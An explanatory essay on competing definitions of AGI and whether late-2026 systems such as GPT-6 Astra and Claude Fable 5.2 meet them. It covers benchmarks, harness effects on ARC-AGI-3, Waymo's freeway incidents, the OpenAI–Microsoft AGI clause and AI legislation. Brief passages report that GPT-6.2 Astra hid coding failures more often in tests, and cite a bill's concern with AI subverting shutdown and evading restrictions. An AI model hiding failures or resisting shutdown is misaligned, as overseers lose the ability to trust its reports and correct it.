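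These are Waymo's figures about its own product, but they are fairly well supported. In a smaller sample of about 50 million miles, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, although its researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Waymo does raise the human figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

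As with AGI, the result also depends on which people you compare the AI with. Waymo compares its AI with all drivers on the road, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher standard, but Waymo says there is no good data on how many miles they drive.

The cars aren't completely independent, because they can contact a person for more information in a confusing situation. Waymo also left freeways out of the analysis because its cars hadn't driven enough miles on them, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The 82% figure therefore applies to a smaller domain than the one where Waymo was carrying passengers by autumn 2026.

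### What went wrong on the freeways

On 9 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering areas where people were working. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California.

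Waymo also issued a recall. The recall documents list eleven incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or an injury. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

It's unclear whether a closed lane is inside or outside the cars' domain. Roadworks are common, and in 2018 Thorn and colleagues had already listed construction zones among the events a driverless car may encounter, so a car built for freeways should arguably handle them. If closed lanes were outside the domain, the cars should have recognised that they were leaving it. Either way, the boundary was hard to enforce because a map doesn't show lanes that closed after it was made.

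Earlier fixes had not been enough. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a previous recall, after cars drove past signs that a ramp was closed. The November incidents happened despite restrictions and corrections made after similar incidents in May. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that regulators are also investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after the company had installed an update to prevent it.

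A person who has never seen a particular arrangement of cones and trucks can usually work out that the road is closed, because they know what roadworks are for. So the final gains in reliability at a narrow job may require quite general knowledge. The incidents don't prove that Waymo's cars are worse than people at recognizing closed roads, since people drive into closed lanes too. A fair comparison would need the rate per mile of freeway for both.

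Waymo responded by narrowing the domain, and its cars kept running on city streets, where their record is good. Narrowing the domain of a general-purpose agent is harder. Its developers can remove a tool, but they can't easily identify all the requests that would lead to a particular kind of mistake.

### Is a coding agent narrow?

A coding agent writes, runs and fixes computer programs. People disagree about whether it is narrow, because programs can do so many things. If you ask a coding agent to sort 2,000 photographs by date, it can write a short program to do it, and it can work with spreadsheets, websites and email in much the same way. Those who don't consider it narrow argue that skill at coding applies to almost everything done on a computer. Sequoia Capital treated coding agents as early examples of its "functional" AGI. Anthropic's experience also supports this view. In January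 2026, it released Cowork, a version of Claude Code for other office work, after noticing that people were already using the coding tool for tasks unrelated to software.

The other side replies that an agent can be able to attempt a task without being good at it. A program can email a supplier who has missed two deliveries, but skill at programming doesn't help much in deciding whether to threaten to cancel the contract.

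Some evidence suggests that agents perform worse outside software. In July 2025, METR found that the best models had time horizons of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. METR thought that poor tools might explain part of the gap, and coding agents can often avoid using the screen. *APEX-Agents*, a January 2026 benchmark from the company Mercor, covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks on the first attempt, at a time when leading models could already solve about 80% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark.

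Both results predate the best models of late 2026, so the scores are out of date. The gap between the two percentages is also hard to interpret, because Mercor's tasks may have been harder. METR's comparison is fairer in this respect, since it measures tasks by how long they take people.

Some gap would not be surprising. An agent can run a program, see that it fails a test and try again, and developers can train models on huge numbers of tasks that a computer can mark. But no automatic test can reliably show whether a legal memo has missed the most important point.

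Much of the disagreement disappears once people state their standard for generality. If an agent only has to make a sensible attempt at each task, a coding agent that accepts any computer task is a general-purpose agent, whatever its makers call it. If it has to do competent professional work, its range shrinks, perhaps to software and similar jobs such as data analysis. A tool that only answers requests about one company's code is narrow by either standard.

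### Could many narrow agents add up to AGI?

In 2019, Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that general AI might not take the form of a single agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Some of the services would develop new ones, so the collection could expand to cover new tasks as people needed them. It could eventually do anything people wanted, though no single system would have every skill or pursue long-term goals of its own.

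*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar possibility "patchwork AGI". It would consist of agents with complementary skills, none of them AGI on its own. The agents might work together like employees of a company, or trade in a market where prices help coordinate what they do. Tomašev and colleagues think AGI could plausibly appear in this form before any single agent qualifies.

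A collection of narrower agents fits some definitions of AGI better than others. OpenAI's charter and Aguirre's definition of "full" AGI both describe the abilities of a whole workforce, so it would be odd to rule out an AI organised like one. Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent, so a collection would have to act as a single agent to count.

However, something still has to divide the work among the specialists and handle tasks that none of them covers. Suppose a widow tells a company that her late husband's new hearing aid has just arrived, and asks what to do. Her message involves a delivery, a refund, a medical device and a bereavement. Whatever reads it has to understand all of these well enough to decide which specialists to involve. If one AI can do this for any message, it must be fairly general, and the collection no longer consists only of narrow agents.

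The collection is also less reliable than its individual specialists, because some work has no specialist and some goes to the wrong one. Suppose the specialists cover 95% of the work, the coordinator sends 98% of that to the right specialist, and each specialist succeeds on 99% of its own tasks. The collection then succeeds on only about 92% of the work (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99).

A company doesn't need anyone who can do every job, just as an airline doesn't need one employee who can fly the planes, repair the engines and settle the tax bill. But employees are people, so they can work outside their specialism when something unexpected happens. Waymo relies on people for the same reason when a car's software can't handle a situation and requests help. Drexler would develop a new service for whatever is missing. This should work for a gap that keeps recurring, such as a new tax form, but it is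 less useful in a strange situation that somebody has to resolve within ten minutes.

Many narrow agents could therefore amount to AGI, but probably only if the collection includes a coordinator with broad understanding. Combining narrow agents would also weaken one of their main advantages, that they are easier to test. If 20 specialists can all pass work to one another, there are 380 possible handovers (20 × 19), not counting longer chains. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that checking each agent separately doesn't show that the whole system is safe, because agents can combine their abilities.

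### Milestones that don't require generality

A narrow agent could matter as much as AGI if its one domain were important enough. AI research is the clearest candidate, since progress there leads to better AI in other fields. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff at a company trying to build AGI. It wouldn't need to be able to do unrelated work, such as drafting a contract, but it might help the company build a more general AI.

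Coding is only part of AI research, though, so the work left to people would limit how much the company gained. Its researchers might gain more by changing how they worked, for example by running many more small experiments, but they would still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. The AI Futures Project therefore has a later milestone for AI that can also do the rest of the research.

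In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large grants towards AI safety, defined "transformative AI" roughly as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't specify any abilities, so an AI that did all the scientific work behind one hugely important technology could qualify, as could a collection of systems that took over most paid jobs. Driverless cars probably wouldn't, even if they replaced every professional driver, because most people do other kinds of work.

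If AI is defined by its effects, nobody can be sure a system qualifies until those effects have happened. A company could, however, test an Automated Coder before relying on it by giving it the coding staff's work for a few months. An AI might also meet every definition of AGI and not be transformative, if it cost far more to run than the people it could replace.

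## Do the AI systems of 2026 meet either definition?

The best AI systems of late 2026 are clearly general-purpose agents, because they plan and carry out many kinds of computer work. Whether any is AGI depends on the definition. They probably fall short of an average adult, though they may match the median skilled worker on most cognitive tasks. There is little direct evidence on whether they outperform people at most paid work. They can solve research-level mathematics problems, but they make errors of judgement that few employers would tolerate in a person.

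### Two announcements and no test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing that day with those words. He was more tentative in remarks quoted by *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), saying that he expected people to date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and that "it might be about this model". Four days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

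Neither man named a test that Astra had passed, and OpenAI's other leaders gave different answers. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, chief executive Sam Altman had said about a week earlier that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI. He expected that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Around the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought the company was 80% of the way to AGI.

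A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game to recent benchmarks. For some of the older tests, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had found the proof. Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

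In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He wanted to see it attempt the ten tasks in a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. They would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

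That bar is strange for a human-level system. The tasks include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and very few adults could do either. Marcus's count may also be out of date. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. One proof doesn't show that a system can convert any proof it is given, but this seems to be progress on the task.

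Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If he is right, Astra would not meet Legg's definition, because a single failure at something people can typically do would be enough to disqualify a system.

The AI systems of 2026 can be compared with each definition separately, and for some definitions the answer is fairly clear. No test can settle the question for everyone, however. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubts that anyone can settle it, because AGI has no definition stable enough to measure against.

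### What the September scores measure

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports very uneven results. The table compares four of them with the results of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What it involves | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
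| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks for agents that use a computer | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable. OpenAI compared Astra only with other AI models, so the table can't show whether an ordinary office worker would beat 41.4% on AutomationBench. The score does show that Astra was a long way from running those business processes without help.

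The OSWorld figure is a partial score, which gives agents credit for completing part of a task. An agent that did three-quarters of every task and finished none could score 75%. OpenAI also used a version of the test that works without internet access, so the result is weak evidence of how well Astra handles live websites. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

The overall pattern fits Marcus's expectation that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer, as it can for many mathematics problems. It is harder to say whether Astra in particular crossed a threshold. Willison notes in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model 61 points on a broad index of intelligence. Sol had the same score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points higher. If Astra was AGI by that measure, at least two earlier models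 were too.

### Why did Astra get two scores on ARC-AGI-3?

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the test based on unfamiliar games, in the standard harness and 99.9% in an adapter suited to OpenAI's models. The two setups differ mainly in how much the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

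OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory in July, when it looked into why Sol was so bad at the games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A person playing this way would forget their plan after each move and have to work it out again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its text output to about a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

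ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses with different amounts of reasoning. The figures in brackets are the cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

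TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. This suggests that preserved reasoning doesn't fully explain the adapter's advantage, since a model with its reasoning switched off should have little to preserve. How the adapter handles the game's history may matter just as much.

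ARC Prize plans to keep publishing both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under identical, minimal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

The adapter score seems fairer for a claim about AGI, because people keep their memories between moves and Astra's customers get the memory features too. The adapter also differs from the harness that helped Claude Opus 4.6 with one game but not another, because OpenAI says the adapter's settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. So it is reasonable to say that the whole system solved the games, but not that the model solved them regardless of the conditions.

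However, the adapter score is a poor basis for comparing models. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Astra also learned the games efficiently. At maximum effort in the adapter, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Astra tracked its plans in a shorthand it invented as it played, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a series of changes to the coloured parts of a puzzle.

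Even so, ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life. Astra has met the efficiency requirement in ARC Prize's definition of AGI for one kind of game, but there is no comparable evidence for learning to manage a difficult client or run a kitchen.

### What changed in November?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with the adapter. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

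GPT-6 Astra's business automation score in the table comes from OpenAI. The remaining figures come from Anthropic's launch comparison, as reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI adapter | 99.9% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3%; Fable 5.2: 79% |
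| Business automation | 41.4% | Fable 5.2: 51.4%; Google's Gemini 4 Carbon: 53.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0: code good enough to add to a real project | 42.8% | Fable 5.2: 49.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2: software engineering | 65.5% | Fable 5.2: 69.9% |

Franzen doesn't name the business automation test, but it is probably AutomationBench. If so, three successive versions of Fable scored 17.4%, 31.4% and 51.4% on it. If scores keep rising at that rate, low scores on this test will soon be poor evidence that AI can't do office work. They were still good evidence in November, when the best models scored little more than 50%.

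Judgement seems to be improving less steadily. In a safety exercise for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, specialists had 16 hours to work on one of two difficult research problems. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task in that time without the model. Yet Anthropic's report, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model overestimated the originality of a small variation on existing work. An expert could correct for this, but someone relying on the model for expertise they lacked might not notice.

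Mowshowitz is harsher about GPT-6.2 Astra, which he says has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and says most of the feedback he has seen is negative. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with". These are impressions, but they come from people who use the models for real work and see problems that benchmarks with clear instructions leave out.

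Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report that in OpenAI's own tests, the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures. It is hard to know how serious this is without the underlying rates, since a rise from 1% to 2% would matter much less than one from 20% to 40%. But any increase is a problem for employers who want to stop reviewing an agent's work, because they would then depend on the agent to report its own mistakes.

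### An agent in charge of a shop

Benchmarks rarely include months of dealing with staff, landlords and suppliers. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes several odd experiments that try to measure how well AI does this kind of work, including a real café and shop where AI managers handle employees, orders and government paperwork on their own.

An AI-run shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave requests without considering the consequences.

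The loss alone is weak evidence, because many new shops lose money at first, even with competent human managers. The errors are more informative. Paying rent requires no special knowledge of retail, and it isn't difficult to check that someone can still open the shop before approving a day off. An AI that can explain why both tasks matter may still fail to do them while making hundreds of other decisions.

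The shop can't show what the latest models would do, though. Its first four months ended by 10 September, a week after Astra came out, so an older model must have made nearly all of these decisions. One shop is also a very small sample. A better experiment would split several similar shops between AI managers and people with no retail experience, then compare their errors as well as their profits.

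Wiblin calls the difference between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. If AI struggles with messy work only because developers have not yet trained it on enough messy tasks, the gap could close quickly. If messy work requires a kind of learning that current models lack, improving their scores on clean benchmarks won't do much to close the gap.

### Have the gaps of early 2026 closed?

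In early 2026, Todd thought AI was worse than almost everyone at managing an errand over a couple of weeks and at judging how confident to be. Both gaps have narrowed, but neither has clearly closed.

Forgetting is now less of an obstacle to long tasks. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can keep notes when it runs out of room for the full history, and it can search its earlier work for details missing from those notes. It can also ask the user a question and continue with other parts of the task while it waits. METR's November results suggest that the best models can finish some tasks that would take a person about a working week.

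But unlike those tasks, which are mostly work, an errand such as redecorating a bathroom is mostly waiting. The agent has to notice when something that should have happened hasn't, such as when a decorator due on Tuesday doesn't turn up. The shop's unpaid rent was a similar failure. A direct and inexpensive test could give an agent a calendar, an email account and 50 such errands, have some of the tradespeople fail to appear, and count how many jobs get done.

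The evidence on confidence is mixed. In OpenAI's test, Astra made false claims about its own abilities at a rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for Sol. Astra is also better at recognising when it lacks information. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked Astra and an older model for a job-hunting website for somebody changing careers. The older model delivered a finished site after more than 13 minutes, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into.

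Asking that question showed better judgement than working longer on a guess, although OpenAI chose the example. The evidence against good judgement includes Mythos 5.2's overconfidence about what is original and reports that GPT-6.2 Astra hides more of its failures. Rabanser and colleagues' results on confidence were also discouraging, though they only cover models up to mid-2026.

### A verdict for each definition

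The table applies the definitions to the best systems of late 2026, each run in a good harness. "Not shown" means the evidence is too weak to support the claim, not that the claim is false.

| Definition | Main evidence | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult (Legg's "minimal AGI") | Learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical player, but misreads ordinary requests; no sign yet that it can manage affairs for months | Probably not |
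| Ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score since GPT-5's 57%; notes still take the place of lasting memory | Probably not |
| Median skilled worker (Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI") | Far above the median in mathematics and strong in programming; weaker in business automation | Possibly |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Little direct comparison with people across occupations | Not shown, and no if physical work counts |
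| General-purpose agent | Does research, programming, design and office work with the same tools | Yes |
| Reliable general-purpose agent | About half marks on business automation; errors of judgement; may hide failures | No |

Astra most easily meets the definition of a general-purpose agent, because the term sets no standard of skill. It would qualify even if it were much less skilled. Huxiu reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick had it build a web page where visitors could walk through a version of the ancient Library of Alexandria, read scrolls and find competing theories of how the library was lost. The project combined programming, historical research, design and storytelling. Huxiu cautions that nearly all such success stories come from people with early access or ties to OpenAI, which is a good reason to doubt how often Astra does this well. The example still shows that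 it can attempt many kinds of work.

Astra's score under the ten-ability definition depends on whether evaluators count the notes it keeps during a long job as memory. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. If Hendrycks and colleagues decided that Astra's notes only hide the same weakness, Astra could score at most 90%, even with full marks for everything else. If they accepted the notes as memory, its total could be higher, but nobody has published the tests that would show by how much.

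The comparison with skilled workers is the hardest to judge, because it allows an AI to be poor at some tasks. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices, which is well beyond most professionals. But Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks, so the answer depends on which ones an evaluator chooses. An evaluator could reasonably conclude that Competent AGI had arrived if the tasks were mostly problems with clear answers, but would probably conclude that it hadn't if they included plenty of management, negotiation and care work.

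The launch provided little evidence that Astra meets OpenAI's own definition, which Brockman might have been expected to use. EconoTimes, a business news site, noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional tasks. A good result wouldn't have been enough, because the charter also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", and doing well on tasks that somebody else has set up doesn't show that a system can do the whole job on its own. But it would have allowed a comparison with people doing paid work, which the scores on mathematics and games can't provide.

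The case for calling these systems reliable agents is stronger than it was a year ago, especially on safety. In an OpenAI test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for Sol. Failures should be rarer on everyday tasks. But a reliable agent also has to complete its work. If it does no damage but leaves half of its business tasks undone, someone still has to finish them and, for now, check which ones it completed.

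## What depends on which definition is used?

The definition of AGI once determined when Microsoft would lose valuable rights to OpenAI's technology, and it still determines whether a forecast about AGI is right. It matters less in law. The European Union regulates AI models by their generality and the computing used to train them, so announcing AGI doesn't change a developer's duties. A bill in the US Congress would ban AI that outperforms people in most areas, as well as much less general systems with particular dangerous abilities.

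### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The 2019 contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

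That wording suits a mission statement better than a contract because it doesn't specify how much work counts as "most" economically valuable work, or who decides whether a system outperforms people at it. This left room for a dispute, since OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft could gain from a delay.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement contained a financial test, which required OpenAI's systems to be able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Willison asks whether AGI had come to mean any system that could earn that much. But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the financial test was added to the requirement to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. A narrow AI that only designed hugely profitable drugs might pass the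 financial test, but it would fail the other requirement because it couldn't do most kinds of work.

The $100 billion figure comes from documents that OpenAI gave to investors. The companies didn't publish the agreement, and OpenAI's three announcements about the partnership between October 2025 and April 2026 don't mention a profit threshold. But the amount is plausible, since Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set that target for its investments of about $13 billion. Passing such a test would show that OpenAI could repay its investors, but it wouldn't show that its AI was as capable as a person.

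In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights would still end after verification, but its rights to models and products would continue through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. A joint statement from OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft on 27 February confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. The statement didn't give the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell what the panel would look for.

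Two months later, the companies replaced the main conditions with fixed terms. The table compares the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April with the earlier ones.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verified AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
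| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Cloud services that can host OpenAI's models for developers | Only Microsoft's until AGI | Any |

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause no longer applied because payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. Greg Brockman confirmed this at the Astra briefing in September. According to a news report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

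The new terms made it much easier for OpenAI to talk about AGI. Under the October 2025 agreement, the expert panel would have reviewed a formal declaration of AGI, and its approval would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. By September 2026, Brockman could welcome reporters to the "AGI era" without anyone having to verify the claim and without changing what OpenAI owed.

Sam Altman was more dismissive, reportedly calling AGI "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term" a few days before the launch. These quotations come from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI, so they need some caution, but they fit his other remarks. Windows Central quotes him saying of AGI on a podcast that "we never defined that". In fact, OpenAI had defined it in both its charter and its contract with Microsoft, but not precisely enough to show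 when a system had met the definition.

### How laws classify AI

The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose AI models but has no category for AGI. A general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and be able to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It doesn't have to act on its own or match a person at any task. "Competently" implies some minimum skill, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines rely mostly on criteria that are simpler to check. A model usually counts if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, regardless of how much computing its training took, because it isn't general.

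Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. They have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, 100 times the lower threshold. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. It may consider how autonomous they are and what tools they can use, but autonomy isn't a requirement. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Europe doesn't check models before their release.

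Training compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before they build a model. But it doesn't reflect the harness, which made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill has little chance of passing the current Congress, where Republicans have a majority. Members have struggled to agree on even much milder rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

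The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, but its definition of superintelligence overlaps with some definitions of AGI. A system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, which is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader because it covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would include an AI exactly at human level. Neither version specifies whether to compare the system with average adults or with experts.

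The bill would ban any system that has even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, so a system wouldn't have to be superintelligent to be illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in a libertarian magazine, names two of these traits, the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. An earlier announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also gives subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous ability.

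| Legal category | What puts an AI in it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model (EU) | Can do a wide range of tasks | Documentation and other basic duties |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) | Usually more than 10^25 training operations | Further duties to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| Advanced AI (US bill) | 10^25 or more training operations | A pause, after which developers need a federal charter |
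| AI with a precursor trait (US bill) | Any one of six traits | A ban |
| Superintelligence (US bill) | Beats people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | A permanent ban |

Neither trait that Reason names requires generality. A narrow agent that could only write and test AI code might have the first. Reason points out that the sponsors, in their own press release, credit today's models with both, so the bill would seem to ban AI that people already use. If so, its effects would depend much more on the list of traits than on the definition of superintelligence.

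Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is a weaker objection, because governments often restrict dangerous technology before anyone gets hurt. But developers need to know whether their systems are legal, and some of the bill's wording is vague. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI helped with the research. Reason notes that people could disagree about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

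Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a law would need to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill mentions once without defining, but it wouldn't need to define human-level ability.

### Two forecasts of "general AI"

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two questions about when the first general AI system will arrive. In each, a single system has to pass four tests.

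| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass as human in a text-only Turing test | Pass as human for two hours with judges who try to expose it, using text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on questions that take common sense to work out what a word refers to | Average 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or programming | Do as well as the top quarter of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
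| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions |

Forecasters have usually expected the stronger system several years after the weaker one. Both questions are about the same future, so most of this gap must come from the difference between their tests, although the two groups of forecasters aren't identical. The model car requirement alone could account for much of it. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to pass the other three tests in 2028 but not to build the car until 2032. The forecaster's date for general AI is then 2032, but it would be 2028 if Metaculus dropped the car requirement, even though the forecaster's view of AI progress hadn't changed.

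A definition that requires passing several tests is also less likely to be met by a given date than a definition that requires only one of them. If four tests each had an 80% chance of being passed by 2030 and the results were unrelated, the chance of passing all four would be 41%, though it would probably be higher in practice.

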